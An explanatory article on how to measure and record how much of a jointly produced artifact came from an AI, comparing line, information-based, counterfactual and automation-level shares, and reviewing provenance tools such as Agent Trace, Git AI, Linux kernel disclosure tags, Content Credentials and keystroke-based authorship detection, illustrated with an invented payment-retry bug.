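# Measuring how much of a jointly produced decision or artifact came from the AI

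## What "how much came from the AI" can mean

People now write reports, programs and mathematical proofs with AI systems, and make decisions on AI advice. Most rules about AI use don't require anyone to measure how much of the result came from the AI. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, reviewed the policies of publishers, professional groups and governments and found that they tended to require an acknowledgement of any AI involvement, with little guidance on distinguishing one kind of involvement from another. A graded attribution goes further and gives the AI a degree or share of the contribution. It can be about at least five different things, and the answers can differ greatly for the same piece of work.

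Most of these AI systems run on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program generates text by repeatedly picking a token and appending it. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and change a project's files, run commands and continue from the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code and reports that each user message leads to around ten actions and an average of 2,400 words of output.

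### An invented case, and a count of its lines

In an invented case, an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to make the payment service try again when a charge gets no reply. The engineer doesn't mention duplicate charges. The agent drafts 170 lines. The engineer deletes 20 of them, edits 30 and adds 50 new ones, so the final change has 200 lines. A second engineer approves it after 40 seconds, and the first engineer merges it into the code the shop runs. One of the agent's lines, which nobody edited, resends a charge as though it were a new one. If the first charge went through and only the reply was lost, the customer pays twice.

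The easiest thing to measure is volume share, the fraction of the words, tokens or lines in an artifact (the finished text or program) that the AI produced. The merged change holds 120 untouched AI lines, 30 AI lines that the engineer edited, and 50 lines that the engineer wrote alone. Counting only the untouched lines gives the AI 120 out of 200, or 60%. Half credit for the edited lines makes it 67.5%, and full credit makes it 75%. These figures differ only in how much credit the AI gets for edited lines, and the code doesn't determine the right amount, because an edit might rename a variable or reverse what the line does. None of the figures counts the 20 deleted lines, although deciding what to delete was part of the engineer's work.

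Companies often report their use of AI in this form. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for the share of new code at Google that is AI-generated. Drawing conclusions about the work behind the code from such a number requires further assumptions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This does not mean that they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. METR still inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the code's quality and verbosity had not changed.

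Shares of activity have the same weakness as shares of lines. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) describes ArtSplit, a mock-up designed to get digital artists to criticise its breakdown of who owns an image. In one version, the artist receives 45% (30 for the prompt, 15 for refinement) and the AI 55% (20 for brainstorming, 15 for the sketch, 20 for iteration). But "iteration" means the AI carrying out the artist's own refinement commands. Crediting those 20 points to the artist would change the split to 65% for the artist and 35% for the AI, even though the picture and what each of them did would be the same.

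Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue in *From Formulation to Articulation*, a paper on AI-assisted proofs in information theory, that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone names the quantity being measured, because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give different estimates. They consider calculating such a split extremely difficult and unnecessary. Naming the quantity answers only part of their objection, because contributions also depend on each other. A person's reformulation may make an AI's lemma possible, and that lemma may make the rest of the person's proof possible.

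### Information instead of length

A good deal of any program is routine, and length treats the routine lines and the inventive ones alike. The informational share tries to correct for this. It is the fraction of an artifact's information content that is traceable to one party's input. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define information as surprise. If a language model gives an output y the probability p(y), the information in y is I(y) = −log p(y), so that an improbable text carries more of it. The same model can also compute how surprising y is once it has the person's input x, which gives I(y|x). The person's share is the part of the surprise that the input removes:

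human share = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Suppose the agent's draft in the invented case carries 2,000 bits of surprise without the engineer's instruction and 1,400 with it (one bit is the surprise in one toss of a fair coin). The instruction then accounts for 600 bits, or 30% of the draft, and the AI for the other 70%. The AI's share by volume is 100%, because the agent produced every line. If the engineer had instead pasted in a finished program and asked the agent to tidy it, the AI's share by volume would still be 100%, but the human share measured in bits would be much higher. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the measured human share was likewise highest when the model polished a person's full text, lower when it worked from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title.

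However, surprise doesn't reliably indicate whether something is correct. The line that charges people twice may be the most common way to write a retry, in which case it carries almost no information.

### A share of the program is not a share of the failure

All the figures so far describe the 200 lines, or the draft behind them. The customers' complaint is about one line, 0.5% of the change, and they would have been charged twice even if the other 199 were flawless. If the agent's line had been sound and the fault had been in one of the engineer's 50 lines instead, the AI's volume share would still have been 60, 67.5 or 75%. Volume share therefore cannot measure who contributed to the failure. It cannot measure who contributed to a success either. Tian and Narayanan point out that a short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem, and its length in the finished paper does not measure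 its importance.

It is tempting to jump to the other extreme. The AI wrote the bad line, so the failure came from the AI, all of it. But the line reached customers only because the instruction left out duplicates and because the review let it through. What an investigator needs is a counterfactual contribution, the difference in the outcome, or in its probability, had one party's part been absent or different. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, write it as a comparison between the action a that someone took and a reference action a′:

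δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

They set negative differences to zero because they are after blame, and an action that made the bad outcome less likely earns none.

The size of the contribution depends heavily on the choice of reference action. Suppose that work done in this way ends in double charges 8 times in 100. If the engineer had written the retries by hand, the figure would have been 5, so using the agent contributed 3 percentage points. If the shop had gone without retries altogether, the figure would have been 0, so building the feature with the agent contributed 8 percentage points. Both answers are correct because each question compares using the agent with a different alternative.

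The people in the case also have counterfactual contributions. If the instruction had required protection against duplicates, the risk would have fallen from 8 in 100 to 1, so the instruction as written gets 7 points. A twenty-minute review would have cut the risk to 2, so the hurried approval gets 6. With the agent's 3 points, the total is 16, twice the actual risk. The total exceeds the risk because a better instruction and a better review would have prevented many of the same failures, and each gets full credit for preventing them. The Shapley value, which averages a party's added effect over every order in which the parties could join, does give shares that add up, but only by adopting a convention for splitting the overlap.

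Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, distinguish between causing a portion of an outcome and contributing to the whole outcome to some degree. If Suzy picks 600 of 1,000 apples and Billy picks 400, each of them caused a portion of the harvest. Many outcomes can't be divided this way, and we can at most say that someone contributed to the whole to some degree. Every double charge depended on the same line, instruction and approval, so although the charges can be counted like apples, they can't be split into one batch of customers that belongs to the AI and another that belongs to the reviewer.

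Their paper also illustrates a limit of with-and-without comparisons. Ten units of a chemical will kill the fish in a river, and company A dumps nine units while company B dumps one. Removing either company's share would save the fish, so the comparison scores the two the same. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that A nonetheless contributed more, and that a measure meant to support judgments of responsibility should reflect how close each cause came to being sufficient by itself. A plain with-and-without test does even worse if each company dumps ten units, because removing either share changes nothing and both companies score zero even though the fish die.

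### Who led

"How much came from the AI" can also mean whether the AI was running the job or helping with it. An automation level ranks this on an ordered scale, from no AI involvement to AI working without a human. The research group Epoch AI proposed such a scale for AI research tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 0, the AI adds nothing. At 1, it is marginal, occasionally useful for a lookup. At 2, it assists while a human drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. The scale gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them, so a 4 does not mean twice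 as much automation as a 2.

The payment change falls between 3 and 4. A rater who focuses on the 50 added lines and the 30 edits might see a person stitching pieces together, while another might see the AI leading, because it produced a nearly complete draft from a short request and then only a round of corrections followed. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

In real use, the AI's share is much smaller for leading the work than for writing it. Anthropic found that people in Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) studied 638 logged conversations with chat assistants and found a steeper divide, with models responsible for 11–26% of shaping the goals and 96–99%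 of the execution. Both studies used a language model to analyze the transcripts, though Kim and colleagues found it over 90% accurate when they checked samples by hand. Company-wide figures show the same gap. The Decoder reported that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, while *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a much lower share for leading research. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, code in the first case and research work in the second.

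Kim and colleagues also found that models tend to add low-level requirements, such as technical constraints and correctness checks, that users rarely specify. In the payment case, neither the engineer nor the agent specified one such requirement, that each charge must go through only once. A method that traces each stated requirement back to whoever introduced it would miss this omission, even though it cost the customers money.

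### Who has to answer for it

Responsibility is what a person or organisation must answer for, and it depends on duties and control as well as on causation. Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* sets out the common philosophical view that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if their action caused it and they were in some form aware of its possible moral consequences. None of the shares above measures that awareness. The second engineer, who reviewed the code, can still bear some responsibility despite having volume and informational shares of zero, because the shop relied on that engineer to check the code and 40 seconds is too short to read 200 lines carefully.

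Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that degree of responsibility is proportionate to degree of causation, other things being equal. In the payment case other things are not equal, because the two engineers had different duties and different chances to notice the fault, the shop decided how much review payment code should get, and the agent's developer had never seen this code. Someone who contributed a great deal to a harm may bear no responsibility for it, for instance because they had no reasonable alternative. Qi and colleagues also allow the reverse, responsibility without counterfactual contribution. They consider a system in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it is not. If the AI decides a case itself and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designer of the hand-over mechanism responsible even if the human would have made the same mistake.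 The counterfactual contribution in that case is zero, because handing the case over would not have changed the outcome.

Degrees of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100%. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue that if a third company dumps enough poison to kill the fish by itself, the first two do not become less responsible, because otherwise wrongdoers could reduce their responsibility by recruiting others. Shares of compensation, however, do have to add up to a total. Apportionment, a court's division of fault or damages among several parties, therefore needs legal rules that measurement can't provide.

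*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes the gap between contribution and responsibility in terms of ownership. The AI may shape the central angle of a text whose every sentence a person wrote, or it may generate most of the text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. Ye worries about what he calls unowned judgment, where an AI-shaped decision enters consequential work and nobody is prepared to stand behind it. Records of who contributed what are evidence on that question but cannot settle it, because they do not show whether a reviewer could explain and defend the verdict. In the 40-second approval, for example, the reviewer put a name to the decision but quite possibly never judged it.

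### Choosing the quantity

Whoever wants a number has to decide first what it is for. The table matches five common uses with the quantity each one needs.

| Use | Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Who supplied the ideas and decisions; informational share as a rough guide | Instructions, successive drafts, edits |
| Disclosure | The AI's role in each main component; volume share if a rule sets a threshold | Notes or logs from the time of the work |
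| Investigation | Counterfactual contribution to the failure | History of the faulty part, the instruction, the review record, a way to rerun the work |
| Liability | Responsibility, with counterfactual contribution as one input | Duties, contracts, what each party knew and controlled |
| Tracking automation | Automation level over many tasks, with volume share beside it | A steady sample of tasks and fixed rating rules |

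People use line counts most readily to assign credit, but credit also depends on what was contributed and by whom. He and colleagues asked 155 employees of one technology company to assign authorship in imagined writing projects, on a scale from −3 (the participant is sole author) to +3 (the partner is). Ratings varied with the amount the partner contributed, the kind of contribution and whether the partner was a human or an AI. They averaged −1.03 when the partner contributed content, such as new ideas, and −1.94 when the partner contributed form, such as grammar or tone. When the partner wrote half the text, the rating was −0.16 for a human colleague and −0.67 for an AI. Which contributions count is also partly a matter of definition. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI image editing, reserves the term "creative contribution" for the ideas, decisions and judgments that shape what a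 work becomes, so the number of lines hardly matters under its definition.

For disclosure, Tian and Narayanan recommend describing what the AI did at each stage of the work and naming the substantial pieces it helped to produce. They also distinguish who produced something from who checked it, so a lemma supplied by an AI is still AI-assisted after the authors verify it. By the same reasoning, 120 agent-written lines did not become human-written when the second engineer approved them. An honest disclosure for the payment change would need no percentage, only a statement that an agent drafted the retry code, one engineer revised and extended it, and another reviewed it very briefly.

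Numbers are hardest to avoid when tracking automation, because the aim is to compare one year with the next. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what share of spending goes to capital. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's faults. A crude rule for handling edited lines is tolerable for tracking as long as it never changes, but it is less suitable for investigating a single failure, where errors can't average out.

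Whoever measures the AI's share also has to choose the quantity early, because some of the evidence is easily lost. A year later the 200 lines will probably still be in the shop's files, where anyone can count them. The wording of the instruction, the 20 deleted lines and the 40 seconds will survive only if somebody recorded them.

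## Recording who did what while the work happens

A provenance log is a record, made while the work happens, of who or what produced each part. In the invented payment case, the log is kept by a hook, a small program that runs before and after each of the coding agent's actions. The hook copies the file before and after the agent writes its 170 lines, and the difference between the two copies is the agent's contribution. The hook stores that difference with the time, the name of the model and a pointer to the conversation in which the engineer asked for retries. Any change made to the file between the agent's actions came from somewhere else, usually from the engineer.

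When the engineer saves the finished change, the logging tool combines these entries into a list of which lines came from whom and links the list to that version of the file. Without that link, an entry for line 88 would refer to the wrong line after somebody inserted thirty lines above it.

Most programmers already track versions in Git, which stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a message. Its blame command finds the commit that last changed a given line. But as the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out, blame can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. In the payment case, it would list the first engineer as the author of all 200 lines, because that engineer committed them.

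### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording what blame leaves out. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published it in January as version 0.1.0 and asked for comments. It defines a file format and lets tool builders decide how to store the records. Each record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines each conversation produced.

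Every range can carry one of four contributor types. "Human" means a developer wrote the code directly, and "AI" means an AI generated it. "Mixed" covers AI output that a human edited and human code that an AI edited. "Unknown" is for code whose origin the tool can't determine. A full record of the payment change would have 120 AI lines, 30 mixed lines and 50 human lines. The 20 lines the engineer deleted aren't in the final file, so no range can include them, but the linked conversation may still show them.

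To find out where one line came from, an investigator takes three steps:

1. Use blame to find the revision (in Git, the commit) that last touched the line.
2. Look up the trace for that revision and that file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

The line numbers in a trace refer to the recorded revision. If the line that charges customers twice is at 118 today but was at 88 when the engineer committed it, step 3 has to use line 88. The range containing that line would then give "AI", the model and a link to the conversation that contains the engineer's instruction.

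This works only if the tool filled in enough fields. Cursor requires a version number, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files. The revision, the link to the conversation and the name of the model are all optional, and the specification's example of a minimal valid record has none of them. It marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI-produced but doesn't tie them to a commit. Step 2 would fail with such a record.

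A range can also have a content hash, a short value computed from its text. The same text always gives the same hash, so if somebody moves the agent's lines to another file, a tool can hash the moved block and match it to the old record. Editing even one character changes the hash, so tracing origin through later edits requires other methods, which the next section describes.

Cursor also says the format isn't meant to track legal ownership or copyright, track which training data influenced the output, or evaluate whether a contribution is good or bad. The record of the faulty line would therefore look just like the record of the 119 other untouched lines. How to handle rebasing, which means replaying commits on top of a newer version, is still an open question. Git gives the replayed commits new identifiers, so a trace that points to the old identifiers no longer matches the replayed commits.

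### Git AI

Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* describes a working open-source extension to Git that records which code came from AI agents. Each time a coding agent writes or modifies code, it calls the extension and reports which lines it wrote. Git AI keeps these checkpoints in a folder inside the project until the programmer commits. It then merges them into an authorship log and attaches the log to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit rather than inside it. A sample note assigns lines 1–8 and 10–21 of one file to one agent session, and lines 9 and 22–30 to another. When a programmer rebases or merges, the extension moves the attributions with the code.

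Git AI labels a line as AI-written when an agent reports writing it. It never tries to detect AI code from its style or with another model. This avoids the false alarms that detectors produce, but code from agents that don't report gets no AI label.

OpenAI now owns Git AI, an extension that counts lines of code written by OpenAI's agents and by competitors' agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. Outsiders can still check how it counts because the extension is open source.

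*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an early draft of an internet standard, makes the whole session the primary record instead of a log of lines. The session includes the messages, the agent's reasoning, and each use of a tool with its result. The list of lines is then derived from the session by picking out the actions that changed files. This derivation is incomplete, and no program yet produced it when the draft was written. I think the session is still the better primary record for an investigator. For the payment change, it would include both the instruction that left out duplicate charges and the 20 deleted lines, and nobody can rebuild either from a list of line ranges. The 40-second approval would be in neither record, because it happened in the shop's review system.

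### Commit trailers and the Linux kernel

Adding a commit trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of a commit message, takes much less effort, and programs can easily search for it. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) endorses a convention that uses "Co-authored-by" for people and "Assisted-by" for AI tools. A trailer applies to the whole commit, so the payment change would get the same "Assisted-by" line as a change in which the AI wrote a single comment.

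Linux kernel developers tried naming the AI tool behind each patch (a proposed change) on a large scale in 2026 and gave it up within the year. In an earlier debate reported by LWN, a Linux news site, most developers favoured naming the tool in the patch itself. One argument was that somebody might later need to find every patch a particular tool had created. The first version of the rule, in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, accordingly called for the agent's name and the model's version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model), on the grounds that naming products gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. The developers adopted the short form, so nobody could search for one tool's patches any more.

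Few contributors used the tag. According to a message on the kernel's mailing list, 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 had it, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3 the figure was about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed that actual AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, complained on the mailing list that a missing tag left him clueless about whether anyone had used an LLM, and that even when the tag was there, he couldn't tell how one had been used. To address the second problem, another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested having the agent add a few words on its role, such as "design, codegen, tests".

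The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer asks for the tag or any other standard mark of AI involvement. AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution, so the line records who is responsible for the change.

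Contributors should still disclose their tools in prose. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks them to be open about which tools they used, which portions the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. A prose disclosure is far more informative than a tag, but harder to find. In discussion, the developers favoured putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced them. The objection goes a little too far, since the kernel's mailing lists have public archives, but an investigator would have to find the right email, and its author may not have disclosed the tool.

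Even if developers had always used the tag correctly, it would have missed some of the AI's contribution. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that kernel developers now also review patches with several AI models. A patch that a person wrote entirely by hand may therefore contain a correction that an AI reviewer suggested.

### Content Credentials for images and documents

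Pictures, recordings and documents are usually not under version control, so the record of who did what has to accompany the file. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founding members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The coalition calls these records Content Credentials.

A camera or editing program that supports the standard writes a manifest, a block of data that it normally embeds in the file. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file. One assertion lists actions, such as creating, opening, cropping or editing the file. Another holds a hash of the file's content. The camera or program collects the hashes of all the assertions into a claim, which it signs. If somebody edits the file in a second program, that program writes a new manifest and includes the old one as the record of an ingredient,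 so the history grows with each step.

Actions can also carry a source type from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC, the press standards body. The vocabulary has separate types for photographs from a digital camera, media generated by a trained model, and composites that include generated elements. The composite type would cover both a photographed street with an AI-generated sky and an AI-generated street with one photographed face pasted in. Marking the region that an action changed would help tell the two apart, but the standard doesn't require programs to do this.

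### What hashes and signatures can show

Anyone who can write to a log can usually rewrite it, and after an accident somebody may want to. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(entryₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Suppose the log of the payment change has ten entries, and somebody alters the third from "AI" to "human". The third entry's hash no longer matches the one included in the fourth. Correcting the fourth entry changes its hash too, which breaks the link to the fifth, and the same happens with each later entry. A person who controls the whole log can recompute all the affected hashes, so the chain protects the log only if someone else holds a copy of the last hash.

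A digital signature gives similar protection. The signer computes it from the record with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If even one character of the record has changed since, the check fails. Birkholz and Heldt propose signing whole agent sessions this way. IETF's *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), another draft, would add signed trailers to commits, with a signature over a hash of all the project's files.

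Git's commits already form a hash chain, because each commit's identifier is a hash of its files, its message and the identifiers of the commits before it. A trailer is part of the message, so nobody can alter it without changing the identifier. Git AI stores attributions in notes, which are outside the commit, so it can add them without touching the project's history, but someone can also rewrite them without changing the commit's identifier. Protection against tampering also depends on the hash function. The sample hashes in Agent Trace come from murmur3, a fast function that works for recognising a block of code that has moved but doesn't protect against someone deliberately constructing a different text with the same hash. Birkholz and Heldt use SHA-256 by default, and nobody knows how to construct such a text for it.

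All these methods protect a record only from the moment it is hashed or signed, so they can't show that the first entry was true. If the engineer's computer records the agent's 120 lines as human and signs the record, the signature will still be valid. Nikon had this problem in 2025, when a photographer showed that its Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce valid Content Credentials for a picture the camera had not originally taken. Nikon revoked the certificates. An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link.

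### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or serve as safety components of products that other EU laws regulate. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by both the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

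Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

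The logs that the Act requires would seldom be enough to measure the AI's share of a decision. For a bank's credit system, Article 12 doesn't require a record of what the loan officer thought before seeing the score, or of whether the officer changed their mind afterwards. The closest it comes to this is for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. These logging duties wouldn't cover the payment change, because an ordinary coding agent working on an online shop is not a high-risk system. The Act's duties to mark and label AI output are separate.

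### How records go wrong

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot in a browser for a function and pastes the answer into the editor. No hook runs, because no coding agent touched the file. Git AI records lines that change between agent runs as human-authored, so the pasted function would count as the engineer's own work. Agent Trace has an "unknown" label, but a tool can apply it only if it detects an irregularity. If the engineer reads the chatbot's answer and types out the same idea by hand, no log of file changes could reveal the chatbot's contribution.

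Some tools record too little. Birkholz and Heldt compared 1,452 sessions from five coding agents and found that Cursor's own session files had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, even though Cursor wrote the Agent Trace specification. Some people don't run the logging tool. Git AI has to be installed on each machine rather than once per project, so a colleague without it can add an agent's code to the same project with no attribution. People may also have reasons to hide AI use. PeskyPotato wants the tags so as to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI, and the kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to reject tool-generated contributions or review them at a lower priority. Disclosing AI use may therefore mean a longer wait for review.

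Records can get lost after they are made. A screenshot of a picture doesn't carry over its Content Credentials, and many websites remove embedded data when they process an upload. The C2PA standard allows for an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, but only if someone set this up beforehand. Records about code can be lost too. Copying a project with Git leaves out the notes by default, and Corbet mentions at least one kernel maintainer who removed the "Assisted-by" tags before applying patches.

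The label "mixed" loses information even when it is recorded correctly. In the payment change, it would cover all 30 edited lines, however much the engineer had changed each one. Comparing the versions from before and after the edit would show how much each line changed, so a tool meant to support later measurement should keep both versions along with the label.

Keeping more of the record reduces privacy. A conversation with a coding agent can contain passwords, customer data and remarks an engineer would not make in front of a manager. Git AI scans and redacts sessions and saves them outside Git so they don't spread with every copy of the code. Its version for teams also calculates the percentage of AI code by project and team and links AI spending to individual changes, so an employer could also use the provenance log to monitor employees. Redaction can also remove evidence an investigator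 needs, for instance if a customer example in the prompt misled the agent.

### Reporting the gaps as bounds

A log with gaps can still give a range for the AI's volume share. Suppose it attributes 50% of a program's lines to AI and 35% to humans, with 15% unknown. The AI's share is then between 50%, if humans wrote all the unknown lines, and 65%, if the AI wrote them all, provided that the other labels are right.

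Leaving out the unknown lines and dividing 50 by 85 gives 59%, which is accurate only if the AI wrote the same share of the unknown lines as of the known ones. The true share may well be higher, because code pasted from a chatbot is a common reason for a gap in the record.

Mixed lines widen the range in the same way, so the earlier line count for the payment change ran from 60% to 75%. For Linux 7.3, the share of commits with some AI help could be anywhere from about 10% to 100% based on the tags, because a missing tag is not evidence that a commit was made without AI.

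The same caution applies to any log that uses "human" as its default label. If a spot check suggests that up to a tenth of the lines logged as human came from a chatbot, the upper bound in the first example rises by 3.5 points, to 68.5%. Without such a check or other evidence for the human label, the upper bound is 100%. The lower bound can also be too high if the log credits the agent with human-written lines that it only moved or reformatted.

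Bounds also affect comparisons over time. If the range is 50–65% one year and 60–70% the next, the AI share may have risen by as much as 20 points or fallen by as much as 5. The records alone show a rise only if the second range starts above 65%.

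## Following text and code through later edits

The 30 edited lines in the payment change are hard to credit because a log usually labels each one only as "mixed". Edit tracing can be more exact. It keeps track of the origin of each passage or line through later changes, and it can do this for single characters.

The procedure needs a series of versions. Some tools save snapshots, which are full copies made every so often or whenever a different author takes over. Others record every keystroke and every insertion by the AI, so a program can replay the session. A program compares two snapshots with a diff, which finds the longest series of characters, words or lines that appears in both versions in the same order. Everything in that series keeps its old label. Anything found only in the newer version gets the label of whoever made the edit. The program repeats this for each successive pair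 of versions until it reaches the final text.

Comparing snapshots can credit text to the wrong author. If an engineer deletes the AI's word "failed" and types "flagged", a character diff can match f, a, e and d and credit them to the AI, although the engineer typed the whole word. A diff also treats a moved paragraph as a deletion and an insertion, so the person who moved it gets credit for writing it unless the tool searches for moved blocks. A keystroke log avoids the first error because it records which letters the engineer removed.

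Tracking authorship by word or line also requires a rule for labeling partial changes, which don't arise when tracking single characters. The label can stay with the first writer, pass to the last editor (as with Git's blame command) or become "mixed". *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that labeling a passage "human" or "AI" can't explain how successive proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped it. It proposes tracing the history of each word and linking every request for a change to the words that changed as a result.

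### One sentence, three AI shares

Suppose the agent also writes a sentence for the shop's manual: "The shop retries each failed charge." The engineer changes it to "The shop retries failed charges." In a second edit, the engineer makes it "The shop retries failed charges once."

Not counting spaces and full stops, the final sentence has 31 characters. The agent supplied 26 of them, and the engineer typed the other five, the "s" and "once". The engineer left four of the six words untouched. The third method uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning the agent's sentence into the final one takes nine steps, four deletions to remove "each" and five insertions. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, which can serve as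 an AI share.

| Method | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Letters supplied by the agent | 26 / 31 | 84% |
| Words the engineer left untouched | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Edit distance from the agent's sentence | 1 − 9/31 | 71% |

The letter count leaves out the deletion of "each", which the edit distance includes. In the word count, the agent loses credit for all of "charges" because one letter was added. None of the three measures distinguishes "once", which changes what the shop will do, from the other edits, which barely affect the meaning.

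Character tracing would also give a new figure for the payment change. If all its lines are equally long and the engineer replaced a fifth of the characters in the 30 edited lines, the AI's remaining text in those lines is equivalent to 24 full lines. The AI's share is then 144 out of 200 lines, or 72%. This is more exact than the earlier figure of 67.5%, which counted half of each edited line as the AI's.

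The history of one line is more useful to an investigator than any of these shares. It would confirm that the agent's first draft already contained the line that charges customers twice, and that the engineer didn't introduce the error while editing.

### How much AI text survives

CoAuthor is a public dataset from 2022 that records 63 paid online writers composing stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) replayed the dataset's 1,447 sessions and labeled each character as coming from the writer or the AI. Writers deleted 7.2% of the characters the AI inserted and 9.6% of their own.

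Programmers kept much less. Davalos and Zhang also analysed RealHumanEval, a collection of 243 records of programmers doing short tasks, with a snapshot every 15 to 45 seconds. The programmers kept intact 14% of the autocomplete suggestions they accepted, and discarded 62%. They discarded 81% of the code they copied from a chat assistant and kept none in full.

The actual contrast is probably smaller than the difference between these numbers. For code, Davalos and Zhang cut each suggestion into overlapping pieces of 20 characters and looked for them in the final file. A suggestion of 40 characters has 21 pieces, and if one character near the middle changes, 20 of them no longer match. In CoAuthor, the same change would lower the AI's count by one character. The writers also received short suggestions, of at most 30 tokens, and chose which to accept. Davalos and Zhang propose that programmers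 rework more because code has to run, but they acknowledge that the people, tasks and suggestion lengths differed too.

These results matter for any tool that estimates the AI's share from accepted suggestions. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), for example, logs each acceptance and the inserted text to estimate how much AI text is in the final draft. Counting everything accepted would only slightly overstate the AI's contribution to prose like CoAuthor's, but for code the estimate could be more than twice the AI's actual contribution.

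Other studies start from a complete AI text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses 869 keystroke logs, containing 236,033 edits, from an experiment in which experts revised scientific abstracts. Half of the 90 abstracts were the human originals and half were AI-generated counterparts, so the origin of every starting character is known. But the logs don't record where the experts got the text they added. The analysis excludes another 22 sessions that appeared to involve AI help.

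### Typing out an AI's text by hand

If someone reads an AI's essay on a second screen and types it into the editor, the measured AI share will be 0%, because the log shows a human typing every character. Researchers have tried to distinguish composing from copying by the rhythm of the typing. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) did so with 99% accuracy for essays. People who were copying typed in long stretches, with short pauses and few revisions. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and Singla, 2025), human judges and detectors that used only the finished text did little better than chance.

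Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, examines where people pause while typing. People who are composing tend to pause longer before difficult words because they are still working out what to write. The correlation between word difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. These ranges come largely from different datasets, so differences in the people and tasks may explain part of the gap.

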